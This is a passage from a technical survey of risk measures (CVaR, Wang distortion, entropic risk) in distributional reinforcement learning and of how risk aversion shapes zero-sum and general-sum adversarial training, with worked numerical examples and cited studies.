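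A critic that takes the quantile level τ as an input makes CVaR even easier to compute. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces each random level τ with ατ, so the levels all fall between 0 and α. For upper-tail CVaR, the levels would be 1 − α + ατ. Sampling only the upper levels makes an agent risk-averse if the critic predicts costs rather than returns, as in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

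### Distortion: reweighting or resampling the quantile levels

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the tail and none to the rest. A *distortion function* g allows other patterns. It never decreases, and it rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. The score is

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ g′(τ) F⁻¹(τ) dτ,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the return at quantile level τ. For N equally likely returns sorted from worst to best, the i-th return gets the weight g(i/N) − g((i − 1)/N). Choosing g(τ) = τ gives the mean, and g(τ) = min(τ/α, 1) gives CVaR. The *Wang distortion* is

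g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + k),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A positive k is risk-averse and a negative k is risk-seeking. With five returns, the weights are:

| | Worst | Second worst | Middle | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CVaR at 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang, k = 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
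| Wang, k = −0.75 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

With k = 0.75, A scores −1.33 and B scores 2.06. With k = −0.75, A scores 8.14 and B scores 3.94.

Ma and colleagues describe two ways to compute such a score from a critic. *Reweighting* keeps the levels fixed and multiplies each quantile by the slope g′(τ). *Resampling* draws a uniform random number u, evaluates the critic at level g⁻¹(u), and takes a plain average of the returns over many draws. Resampling needs a formula for g⁻¹ and a critic that accepts any level. Reweighting is inaccurate when there are few quantiles. With five, the slopes of the Wang function at the midpoint levels give weights that add up to 0.93, so a guaranteed return of 10 would score 9.3. Using the differences of g in the table as weights avoids this error.

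Dabney and colleagues define their distortion as the function they apply to the sampled levels, which is the inverse of g. In their notation, a positive parameter in the Wang formula raises the levels and makes the agent risk-seeking. The same formula with the same parameter sign therefore has opposite meanings in the two papers.

If g′ never increases with τ, a worse return never gets less weight than a better one, and the score is called a *spectral risk measure*. Every spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, where the mean is CVaR at level 1. Moghimi and Ku list a mixture of the mean and CVaR among the common choices. Half the mean plus half of CVaR at 0.4 gives a score of 0.5 for A and 2.25 for B.

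### The entropic measure

The *entropic* measure is not a distortion. It weights returns by their size, not by their rank:

ρ(Z) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)].

The entropic risk score is the logarithm of the average of exp(−βθᵢ) over the quantiles θᵢ, divided by −β. A positive β makes the score risk-averse, a negative β makes it risk-seeking, and the score approaches the mean as β approaches zero. With β = 0.1, A scores 0.64 and B scores 2.90. The single return of −10 contributes 58% of the sum of exponentials for A.

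For small β, the score is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance, so it also depends on the reward scale. If all rewards are divided by 10, A has the higher score, 0.37 to 0.30. Petrik calls the measure often impractical because it depends on the reward scale and is hard to interpret. Its main attraction is how it behaves over many steps, explained below.

### How the measures compare

The last column of this table shows what happens to A's scores if its best return rises from 12 to 17 and nothing else changes.

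| Score | A | B | A with 17 in place of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean − 0.1 × standard deviation | 3.25 | 2.86 | 4.13 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | −1.6 | 2.8 | −2.6 |
| CVaR at 0.4 | −3 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Upper-tail CVaR at 0.4 | 10 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Wang, k = 0.75 | −1.33 | 2.06 | −1.05 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.90 | 0.90 |

The change can only help the protagonist, but it lowers the variance score from −1.6 to −2.6. A measure is *monotone* if improving an outcome never lowers the score, so the variance score is not monotone. The standard-deviation score isn't either, though showing this takes a more extreme example. With λ = 0.1, a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with a probability of 1 in 200 scores about −0.2, while having no ticket scores 0. CVaR, the Wang score and the entropic measure are all monotone. Ma and colleagues also use a mean-semideviation score, which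 penalises only returns below the mean.

CVaR stays the same when only the best return improves, which makes learning harder. If an untrained robot fails in its worst tenth of episodes whatever it does, its CVaR at 0.1 doesn't rise when it starts to succeed in the others. This problem is known as "blindness to success". CVaR estimates are also noisy, because only a fraction α of the data affects them. Resampling puts every draw in the tail but adds no data there.

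Ma and colleagues tested several measures on two simulated navigation tasks with a danger zone that imposed random penalties. In the easy task, where the agent was a moving point, training on CVaR at 0.1 raised the mean of the worst tenth of returns from −13.6 for the risk-neutral agent to −10.8, the best result of any measure. In the harder task, where a four-legged robot had to learn to walk as well as navigate, training on CVaR at 0.1 gave a worst-tenth mean of −1,623, far below the risk-neutral agent's −813. The Wang score with k = 0.75 did best, with −651, and also had the highest average return. Each result comes from only five training runs, but the large gap suggests that directly maximising the mean of the worst tenth is sometimes a poor way to raise it.

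Most of these differences disappear with a Gaussian critic. If the predicted return has mean m and standard deviation σ, CVaR at 0.1 equals m − 1.75σ, CVaR at 0.4 equals m − 0.97σ, and the Wang score equals m − kσ exactly, so choosing between them is the same as choosing λ in the standard-deviation score. The entropic score becomes m − (β/2)σ², which is a variance score. CVaR can differ from a mean-deviation score only if the critic can represent skewed distributions.

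### Putting the score into the learning update

When there are only a few actions, the agent computes a score for each and takes the action with the highest score. Dabney and colleagues estimate the scores from sampled levels and use the same rule to pick the next action in the critic's training target. The critic still learns the full distribution of returns, and the risk measure affects the critic only through the choice of actions.

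*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the network stays the same and only the sampling of levels at decision time changes. Changing the sampling can therefore make a trained risk-neutral agent cautious without retraining. But the agent's critic learned the returns that follow when all *later* choices are risk-neutral, so the scores would be somewhat wrong for the cautious agent.

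When actions are continuous, such as motor forces, the actor network adjusts its action to raise the score, in the direction of the score's gradient. For a distortion measure, that gradient is the weighted sum of the gradients of the quantiles. For the mean-deviation scores it is

∂m/∂a − λ ∂σ/∂a with the standard deviation, and ∂m/∂a − 2λσ ∂σ/∂a with the variance.

The extra factor of 2σ helps explain why variance penalties can block learning. At the crossing in the previous section, σ was 66. With λ = 0.1, an actor would give up 13 points of mean return to reduce σ by one point under the variance score, but only 0.1 under the standard-deviation score.

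Ma and colleagues learn separate distributions for the rewards and the soft actor-critic bonuses, then apply the risk measure only to the rewards, so the bonuses don't affect the risk score. The two networks share every layer except the last, so learning both distributions takes little extra computation.

A less obvious problem arises when the policy is random. The actor usually averages the scores of the actions it samples, but this is not the policy's score. If a protagonist plays A and B with equal probability, the average of their CVaRs at 0.4 is (−3 + 1.5)/2 = −0.75, but the CVaR of its ten equally likely returns is (−10 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = −1. The average is too high because it leaves out the uncertainty about which action will be sampled. The same error occurs when the actor averages scores over the adversary's sampled actions, and it can be large if one of those actions is far more damaging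 than the rest.

### Static and dynamic risk

So far the score has concerned a single decision. Over an episode, a *static* risk measure scores the total return once, as seen from the start: ρ(Z). A *dynamic* risk measure applies ρ again at every step, working backwards from the end:

ρ(R₀ + γρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + …))).

In each state, the updates described above score the full distribution of future returns and take the action with the best score, a procedure that Moghimi and Ku call *iterative*. It optimizes neither the static nor the dynamic objective. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) proved that taking the action with the best CVaR at every step can miss both optima.

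One of their examples, with numbers filled in, is a game of coin tosses with no discounting. Heads on the first toss gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Tails gives 0 and leads to a choice between a certain 0.1 and a second toss that gives 1 or 0. The agent's objective is a high CVaR at level 0.4. After tails, the second toss has a CVaR of 0 because it gives 0 half the time, so the iterative rule chooses the certain 0.1. Each episode then returns 0.1 or 1 with equal probability, for a CVaR of 0.1. An agent that always tosses again ends with 0 only a quarter of the time. Its worst 40% of episodes consist of the 25% that return 0 and another 15% that return 1, so its CVaR is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375.

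The iterative rule fails because it keeps the level at 0.4 after tails, even though getting tails was already bad luck. Half of all episodes reach the choice, and that half contains all of the worst 40%. Those worst episodes therefore make up 80% of the episodes that reach the choice, so the right level after tails is 0.8. At that level, the second toss scores 0.375, which beats 0.1.

Mean-deviation scores have the same problem. With λ = 1, the standard-deviation score of the second toss is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so an agent following the iterative rule again takes the 0.1. Over the whole episode, however, tossing again scores 0.32 and taking the 0.1 scores 0.10.

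A dynamic measure is consistent over time, so the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later, and the optimal policy depends only on the current state. But *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that such a measure compounds the risk of bad outcomes at every step. Suppose the agent must choose at the start between a certain 0.1 and the full two-toss gamble, with the second toss compulsory after tails. Dynamic CVaR at 0.4 values the second toss at 0, and therefore the whole gamble at 0, so the agent takes the certain 0.1 even though the gamble pays 1 three times in four. Over ten steps, the score can depend on only the worst 0.4¹⁰ of episodes, or about one in ten thousand.

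Petrik adds that dynamic CVaR can assign different values to two policies with identical return distributions. An experimenter therefore cannot compute it from a list of episode returns, which makes claims about it hard to check. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) derives separate learning rules for dynamic CVaR, because computing the risk from an ordinary learned distribution does not guarantee the correct value.

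The entropic measure avoids the conflict because applying it step by step gives the same result as applying it once to the whole return, provided β is multiplied by γ at each step. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, cite a proof that within a broad class of measures, only the entropic measure and its limiting cases, the mean and the worst case, have this property. With γ = 0.9, β falls to about a third of its starting value after ten steps, so the agent becomes steadily less risk-averse.

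### Optimising the whole episode with an extra state variable

To maximise the CVaR of the whole episode, the agent has to keep track of the rewards it has received so far. For a fixed threshold q in the CVaR formula, maximising CVaR means minimising E[max(q − Z, 0)], the average amount by which the return falls short of q. This is an ordinary expectation, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it if the state includes the remaining threshold, which changes from q to (q − r)/γ after a reward r.

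In the coin game, the 0.4-quantile q of the best policy's return is 1. After tails, the remaining threshold is still 1. Taking the certain 0.1 would fall short of that threshold by 0.9, while a second toss would fall short by 0.5 on average, so the agent correctly tosses again.

This leaves the *outer optimisation*, the search for the right q. Lim and Malik describe a standard approach that alternates between finding the best policy for the current q and resetting q to the α-quantile of that policy's return. This approach can get stuck on a worse policy. If the agent in the coin game starts by taking the certain 0.1, the 0.4-quantile of its return is 0.1. With q = 0.1, the certain payment never falls below q but the second toss can, so neither the policy nor q changes again. Trying many values of q would find the better policy.

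Moghimi and Ku extended the approach from CVaR to all spectral risk measures with a bounded weighting. The extra state variables are y, the discounted reward collected so far, and the current discount γᵗ. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a concave function h, which plays the role of the threshold. For CVaR, h has slope 1/α below the threshold and is flat above it. For a weighted average of several CVaRs, it has one kink for each level.
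2. With h fixed, train a quantile critic and a policy that picks the action with the highest E[h(y + γᵗZ)].
3. Use the critic's quantiles at the start of the episode to compute a new h, for which there is a closed formula.
4. Repeat from step 2.

They proved that step 2 converges to the best policy for the current h and that further rounds never lower the objective. They did not prove that the rounds reach the best h, and the coin game shows how they could stall. Searching over all thresholds is feasible for CVaR, which needs only one number, but takes too much computation when h has many kinks. The original algorithm handles only a limited set of discrete actions. Moghimi and Ku later turned it into an actor-critic method that can be used for continuous control.

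The agent's effective risk level now changes during the episode. In a simulated trading task, an agent trained on CVaR at 0.5 made an early gain, and its level fell to 0.17 at the next step. It became more cautious because only outcomes that left its total below the threshold counted, and fewer of the remaining outcomes could do that. Lim and Malik observe that an agent with enough reward in hand can also take more risk. Both responses are possible because the objective does not penalize a gamble that cannot bring the total below the threshold.

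Several earlier algorithms used the current risk level as the extra state variable, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs a problem in which the optimal actions for different starting levels are incompatible. Moghimi and Ku therefore compute the levels only to explain what a finished policy is doing.

Remembering the reward so far slows learning. The agent may have to experience the same step under many different thresholds, and in the usual formulation it receives a reward only at the end of the episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) finds such sparse rewards even in a recent distributional method. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) trains its static benchmark without a critic. It simulates a batch of complete episodes, computes their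 CVaR and adjusts the threshold and the policy network together by gradient descent. The agent learns a *precommitment* strategy, which means it keeps to the plan that was best at the start even where recalculating would favour a different one.

The practical benefit of optimising the whole episode is less clear than the theory. In Moghimi and Ku's trading task, at level 0.5, their method reached a CVaR of 0.27, against 0.14 for the iterative rule. At level 0.2, the iterative rule did slightly better, −0.17 against −0.21, though with a lower mean return. On a simulated lunar lander in gusty wind, results varied so much between the five training runs that most comparisons are inconclusive. Agents trained on an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at level 0.2 had the highest average CVaR at that level, −2.9, while agents trained by the same method on that CVaR alone averaged −13.5. As in Ma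 and colleagues' walking task, giving some weight to good outcomes seems to have improved even the bad ones. Neither experiment included an adversary, and the convergence proofs cover only a single agent.

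## Choosing the adversary's objective, and when the game stays zero-sum

When the protagonist maximises a risk score ρ(Z) instead of its mean return, the designer must choose what the adversary minimises. The game stays zero-sum if the adversary minimises the same score, but not if it minimises the mean return or something else, such as the time until a collision.

### The exact opponent is risk-seeking

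In a zero-sum game the adversary maximises −ρ(Z). To see what attitude to risk this implies, rewrite it in terms of the adversary's own return, W = −Z. Since W has the opposite mean to Z and the same variance,

−(E[Z] − λ Var(Z)) = E[W] + λ Var(W).

The protagonist's penalty for variance has become a bonus for the adversary. The same thing happens with the standard deviation.

For CVaR, negation reverses the order of the returns, so the protagonist's worst fraction α is the adversary's best fraction α:

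−CVaR_α(Z) = mean of the best fraction α of W.

The adversary therefore maximises its upper-tail CVaR at the same level. With the Wang and entropic scores, the adversary uses the protagonist's measure with the sign of k or β reversed. In every case, the exact opponent of a risk-averse player is equally risk-seeking, so a designer who wants a zero-sum game cannot choose the adversary's risk level separately.

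Suppose the two five-return distributions from the previous section now come from two attacks open to the adversary. The protagonist's returns are −10, 4, 6, 8, 12 under attack A and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 under attack B. A risk-neutral adversary picks B, because the protagonist's mean return is 3 under B and 4 under A. An adversary that minimises the protagonist's CVaR at 0.4 picks A, because the −10 return brings the CVaR down to −3, compared with 1.5 under B.

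### When the two players' risk levels differ

If the protagonist maximises mean − λ_P × variance and the adversary minimises mean − λ_A × variance, their payoffs sum to (λ_A − λ_P) Var(Z), so the game is zero-sum only if λ_A = λ_P. Otherwise it is *general-sum*, and some changes can benefit both players.

With λ_P = 0.1 and λ_A = 0, the adversary prefers attack B because it has the lower mean. The protagonist also prefers B, which it scores at 2.8, compared with −1.6 for A. Unequal CVaR levels can also make both players prefer B, as happens when the protagonist's level is 0.4 and the adversary's is 0.9. Two risk-averse players both prefer B as well, because a risk-averse adversary wants to avoid the outcome in which the protagonist gets 12.

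*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) gives an example with two risk-averse players. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if both choose the same of two actions, and otherwise nothing changes hands. Both players use the entropic measure, and each is averse only to the randomness in the other's choice. Their scores are not zero-sum even though the payments are, because a change in one player's strategy can raise both scores. For illustration, suppose β is 10 for both and player 2 chooses the first action 40% of the time. If player 1 raises its own probability of the first action from 20% to 40%, its score rises from 0.29 to 0.47, because its result now depends less on what player 2 does. Player 2's score also rises, from −0.58 to −0.56, because the two match less often.

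Leaving the zero-sum case has two main drawbacks. First, the protagonist's equilibrium payoff may no longer be guaranteed. In an ordinary zero-sum game, that payoff is also its *security level*, the most it can be sure of against any opponent. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains that equilibrium payoffs in a general-sum game can lie above the security level. A good score against an adversary with other aims may therefore reflect those aims more than the protagonist's robustness. Second, an equilibrium may be harder to compute. Efficient methods exist for zero-sum matrix games, but Mazumdar and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone) is believed to be intractable in general-sum games, even with two players.

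Pan and colleagues say that their game becomes zero-sum when the two λs are equal. Equal λs are necessary but not quite sufficient in their method. Each player has its own ensemble, trained on its own experience, so the two variance estimates can still differ.

### A zero-sum game without a saddle point

Equal risk levels make the game zero-sum, but they don't ensure that it has a saddle point. Consider a single round with these payoffs to the protagonist, who chooses the row while the adversary chooses the column:

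| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 3 |

With expected payoffs, the protagonist plays row 1 two-thirds of the time, the adversary plays each column half the time, and the value is 1 whoever commits first. In the CVaR version, the protagonist maximises CVaR at 0.8, which is the average of the worst 80% of outcomes, and the adversary minimises it.

Suppose the protagonist commits first, playing row 1 with probability x. Against column 1, it gets 2 with probability x and −1 otherwise. Removing the best fifth of outcomes and averaging the rest gives a score of (2(x − 0.2) − (1 − x))/0.8 = 3.75x − 1.75. Against column 2, it gets 0 with probability x and 3 otherwise, so its score is 3(0.8 − x)/0.8 = 3 − 3.75x. The first score rises with x and the second falls, so the protagonist can guarantee at most 0.625, the value at which they meet when x = 0.633.

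Suppose instead that the adversary commits first, playing column 1 with probability y. Row 1 then scores 2.5y − 0.5 and row 2 scores 3 − 5y, so both score 0.667 at y = 0.467. The protagonist cannot do better by mixing, because choosing each row with probability 0.5 scores only 0.54. The adversary can therefore hold the protagonist to 0.667 but no lower. This game has no saddle point, because the value differs depending on which player commits first.

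The true gap is wider, because 0.625 was calculated for unmixed replies only. This restriction would not matter with expected payoffs, since some single column is always a best reply. With CVaR, if the protagonist plays x = 0.633 and the adversary chooses between the columns with equal probability, the score drops to 0.52. The protagonist can guarantee at most 0.511 against every reply, mixed or not.

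This happens because CVaR is not linear in the probabilities. Against y = 0.467, each row scores 0.667, but an even mixture of them scores 0.54 because mixing spreads out the returns. The protagonist has to randomise to avoid being predictable, but randomising lowers its CVaR. The adversary has the opposite attitude to risk, so mixing does not count against it.

Economists knew of this problem well before researchers began training robots against adversaries. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, studied a two-by-two game, zero-sum in money, with unequal prizes a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If at least one player strictly dislikes randomising, the game has no equilibrium, because one player wants to switch from any pair of fixed actions and the player who dislikes randomising will not do it. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation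 Maximizers*, proved that almost all games between such players have no mixed equilibrium. Mean minus variance is one of the scores that cause this problem. Mean *plus* variance, the risk-seeking version, does not, so the protagonist's risk aversion is what removes the saddle point. Fiat and Papadimitriou also show that one risk-averse player is enough to rule out an equilibrium in Crawford's game, even if the other is risk-neutral.

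It is also hard to tell which games are affected. Fiat and Papadimitriou argued that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, but *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2015) reported gaps in the two-player proof. It then proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard for two players with either a variance or standard-deviation penalty. Any general test is therefore likely to be impractical for large games.

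### Which randomness the score covers

A saddle point can return if the protagonist's score leaves out some of the randomness. In the example:

| What the protagonist's CVaR covers | Protagonist commits first | Adversary commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' random choices | 0.511 | 0.667 |
| Only the adversary's | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

For the middle row, the protagonist scores each of its own actions separately and averages the scores. For the last row, it also scores each adversary action separately. Every payoff in the table is certain, so risk aversion then has no effect and the result equals the risk-neutral value.

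The last row is close to what Ren and colleagues do. Their objectives average the score Q − λσ over both players' sampled actions, which gives an ordinary matrix game at the current step. In theory this solves the saddle-point problem, but only by ignoring the risk that the players' current choices create. In longer episodes, the objectives again include risk from the players' choices, because the critic's return distribution includes both players' later random choices.

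Most existence theorems make a similar restriction. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if each player is averse to the randomness of its opponents and the environment but not to its own. Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures*, first average over the players' choices, then apply CVaR and similar measures only to outside randomness, which they represent with samples of the payoff table. Equilibria exist in these games too, but computing even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, as it is in ordinary general-sum games.

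However, these theorems concern risk-averse players, and the exact opponent is risk-seeking. The argument therefore fails in Gangwani and Sinha's setting. When an adversary mixes two attacks, averaging their effects narrows the spread over the outside randomness. A risk-seeking adversary prefers a wider spread, so it is now the player that resists mixing.

The entropic measure avoids the difficulty without leaving anything out. Maximising −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)] ranks policies in the same order as maximising E[−exp(−βZ)], which is an expected payoff on a different scale, so the usual minimax theorem applies. With β = 0.2, the example has a saddle point at which the protagonist plays row 1 67% of the time, the adversary plays column 1 45% of the time, and the score is 0.80 whichever player commits first. *Zero-sum Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Games* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2016) proves the corresponding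 result for games with many steps and discounted rewards, for both signs of β. The proof assumes bounded rewards and some continuity conditions, which hold whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

### Q-learning with exponential objectives

Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, built a learning algorithm on this measure. Risk-Averse Multi-Agent Q-Learning (RAM-Q) keeps one table of values for the protagonist and one for the adversary, each with an entry for every state and pair of actions. A step works as follows:

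1. In the current state, treat the two tables as a matrix game, compute a mixed equilibrium, and draw both actions from it, with occasional random actions for exploration.
2. Observe both rewards and the next state, and compute the equilibrium there.
3. For each player, compute the error δ, which is the reward plus γ times the average value at the next equilibrium, minus the current table entry.
4. Change the protagonist's entry by the learning rate times 1 − exp(−b_P δ), and the adversary's by the learning rate times exp(b_A δ) − 1, where b_P and b_A are positive.

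With b_P = b_A = 1, a surprise of +1 moves the protagonist's entry by 0.63 and a surprise of −1 moves it by −1.72, before scaling by the learning rate. The same surprises move the adversary's entry by 1.72 and −0.63, so the protagonist learns more from bad surprises and the adversary learns more from good ones. If the rewards are exact opposites and b_P = b_A, the two tables remain negatives of each other and the game stays zero-sum. Gao and colleagues allow b_P and b_A to differ, so their method also covers general-sum games.

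They prove that RAM-Q converges to an equilibrium if one exists, but only under strong assumptions about the matrix games encountered during training. They say these assumptions are easily broken. With discounting, the update also differs from the stated objective, which is the exponential of the whole discounted return. That objective requires b to be multiplied by γ at each step, but the update keeps b fixed.

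Solving a matrix game at every step takes a lot of computation, so Gao and colleagues also designed a more practical version, RA3-Q, which has no convergence guarantee. It trains several tables per player and uses their disagreement to steer the protagonist towards stable actions and the adversary towards unstable ones. They tested it in a simulated market that replayed real trades in one stock, and compared its Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by its standard deviation) with that of a risk-averse learner trained without an adversary. RA3-Q scored 0.93 and the other learner 0.53 against RA3-Q's own adversary, and they scored 1.07 and 0.95 when random traders were added instead. RA3-Q had trained against the adversary in the first test, so the smaller gap in the second is a better guide to other disturbances. Neither comparison isolates the effect of making the adversary risk-seeking.

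### How variance can mislead the adversary

A variance bonus rewards the adversary for making the protagonist's return uncertain, even when guaranteed failure would do more harm. In Ren and colleagues' driving task, the protagonist's return, including a small time penalty, is about 100 if it passes the crossing and about −115 if it crashes. If the adversary can set the crash rate c, the protagonist's mean return is 100 − 215c and the variance is 215² × c(1 − c).

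| Crash rate | Mean | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Mean − 0.1 × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 89 | −130 | 85 |
| 52% | −12 | −1,166 | −23 |
| 100% | −115 | −115 | −115 |

An adversary that minimises the variance score does best at a crash rate of 52%. Even if it could cause a crash every time, it would choose not to, because certainty removes the variance. In general, with a gap D between the two returns, its best crash rate is 1/2 + 1/(2λD), or 100% if that is smaller. The fault disappears in this task only if λ is below 1/215 (about 0.005).

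The protagonist's behaviour is distorted too. It prefers a certain crash, which scores −115, to a 5% risk of one, which scores −130. Training such a pair could go badly wrong even though the game is exactly zero-sum.

With the standard deviation and λ = 0.1, the adversary prefers a crash rate of 99.8%, and the protagonist prefers a certain crash only when the alternative is a crash risk above 99%. The fault returns as λ grows, and at λ = 1 the adversary would prefer a crash rate of 85%. Ren and colleagues write their penalty as λσ with λ = 0.1 but call σ the variance, so anyone who implements it with the variance would build the faulty version.

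### Choosing an objective

If the aim is the best possible guarantee on the protagonist's risk score, the adversary should minimise that score at the same level, preferably using the same critic. The order of learning also matters when there is no saddle point. A deployed policy is fixed before it meets its conditions, so the relevant figure in the example is 0.511, not 0.667. This is a reason to train the adversary thoroughly against each version of the protagonist before updating the protagonist again.

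The score should be monotone, so that the adversary never gains by letting the protagonist do better. With a variance penalty, λ ≤ 1/(2D) guarantees this, where D is the full range of possible returns, but it may leave very little risk aversion. Gangwani and Sinha list an alternative that replaces the standard deviation with the average absolute distance from the mean and is monotone for λ up to 0.5, whatever the range. CVaR is monotone but has a flat region. At level 0.1, the crossing scores −115 at every crash rate from 10% upwards, so the adversary gains nothing by raising the rate further. Gangwani and Sinha also use a form that adds some weight on the mean, which rewards the adversary for causing more crashes. The entropic measure is the natural choice if a saddle point matters most, provided that the reward scale is fixed.

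A general-sum adversary is sometimes better. A zero-sum adversary may cause only minor disruption, so *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-sum adversary that tampers with the car's sensor readings and earns a reward only for collisions. The method raised the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods, but it also added constraints on the driving agent's training, so the adversary's objective may explain only part of the gain. A collision reward is simple and needs no return distribution, but the designer has to know in advance which failures matter. In Ren and colleagues' task, the crash penalty already dominates the reward, so zero-sum and general-sum adversaries would probably behave similarly.

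When the second player instead stands for real people, such as other drivers, who also want to avoid accidents, the realistic model has two risk-averse players. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* (2016) gives each player its own CVaR level and assumes that everyone knows the others' levels. *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games* (2024) uses strong monotonicity, a condition under which learners with different levels reach the equilibrium. Strong monotonicity roughly means that each player's incentives depend more on its own action than on the other players' actions.

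*Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* (2020) defines an equilibrium based on probabilities instead of expected payoffs. Every finite game has one, even when it has no ordinary equilibrium. In Crawford's alternative, an *equilibrium in beliefs*, a player can choose a single action while its opponent remains unsure which one. This suits human opponents better than it suits adversarial testing, where the adversary can practise against the finished policy and learn what it does.

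Mazumdar and colleagues' approach is probably the easiest to combine with current training methods. They add a bonus for randomness to each player's objective, much like the one in soft actor-critic, so neither player optimises perfectly. If the bonuses are large enough, standard learning algorithms can compute an equilibrium in any finite matrix game, and the more risk-averse the players are, the smaller the bonuses need to be. But this equilibrium is between deliberately imperfect players, so a protagonist trained this way could still be vulnerable to an adversary that optimises fully.

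## Why risk aversion already implies an adversary, and what a second one adds

A protagonist that maximises CVaR faces an imaginary opponent even when it trains alone. This opponent can make bad random outcomes more likely, up to a limit set by α, but it cannot push the robot or steer another car. The limit set by α determines which unseen conditions a risk-averse policy is protected against and which ones require a real adversary in training.

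### CVaR as the worst reweighted mean

Suppose the opponent may multiply the probability of each outcome by a weight ξ. No weight can be negative or larger than 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The lowest mean return the opponent can produce is the CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = min_ξ E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

This is the *dual form* of CVaR. In the earlier examples, the five equally likely returns were −10, 4, 6, 8 and 12. At α = 0.4 the largest allowed weight is 2.5. The opponent puts it on the two worst returns, which raises their probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5 each and leaves nothing for the others. The mean is then 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 4 = −3, the same as the average of the worst 40%. At α = 0.3 the largest allowed weight is 3.33, so −10 gets two-thirds of the probability and 4 gets the rest, for a mean of −5.33. At α = 1 every weight has to be 1, which gives the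 ordinary mean.

The dual form guarantees that a policy with a CVaR of c at level α in training has an average return of at least c under any new condition that makes no episode more than 1/α times as likely as it was in training. This holds because the opponent could have chosen any such reweighting. At the crossing from the earlier sections, where a pass returns 110 and a crash −110, a policy with a 10% crash rate has a mean return of 88 and a CVaR at level 0.5 of 66, which is also its mean return if the crash rate doubles. Maximising CVaR therefore raises a lower bound on the average return over a set of conditions, and this is the main theoretical reason to expect risk-averse training to generalise better in the worst case.

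### Spreading the reweighting over an episode

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that the opponent can also act step by step. At each step it multiplies the transition probabilities by factors it chooses. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any episode must not exceed a budget η. The lowest expected return it can cause is the CVaR at level 1/η. (The paper uses costs, so its signs are reversed.) This holds because the probability of an episode is the product of its transition probabilities, so the factors multiply into a single weight for the whole episode. That weight lies between 0 and η and averages 1, as the dual form requires.

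The earlier coin game shows how the budget works. Heads on the first toss returns 1, and after tails a second toss returns 1 or 0. At α = 0.4 the budget is 2.5. The opponent doubles the probability of tails on the first toss from 0.5 to 1, which leaves a budget of 1.25. It then raises the probability of tails on the second toss from 0.5 to 0.625. The expected return is 0.375, the CVaR found earlier. The budget of 1.25 left after the first toss corresponds to a level of 1/1.25 = 0.8, the correct risk level after tails.

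If the opponent instead received a fresh budget of 2.5 at every step, it could make tails certain both times and hold the return to 0, which is the gamble's value under dynamic CVaR. Static CVaR corresponds to an opponent with one budget for the whole episode, and dynamic CVaR to one whose budget is renewed at each step. Chow and colleagues credit the dynamic result to earlier work by Osogami and call that opponent very conservative, since the worst can happen every time.

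The factors in the paper's theorem depend only on the time, the current state and the next state, but whether an episode belongs to the worst fraction also depends on the rewards already received. For the equality to hold in general, the opponent has to remember something about the episode so far, which the remaining budget can provide.

### ACReL: training the imaginary opponent

Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, replaced the imaginary opponent with a neural network that learns. In their method, ACReL, each step goes as follows:

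1. The agent observes the state and chooses an action.
2. The adversary sees the probabilities of the possible next states and its remaining budget. It chooses a factor for each next state, none larger than the budget.
3. The simulator draws the next state from the altered probabilities. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r.
4. The simulator divides the adversary's budget by the factor of the state it drew.

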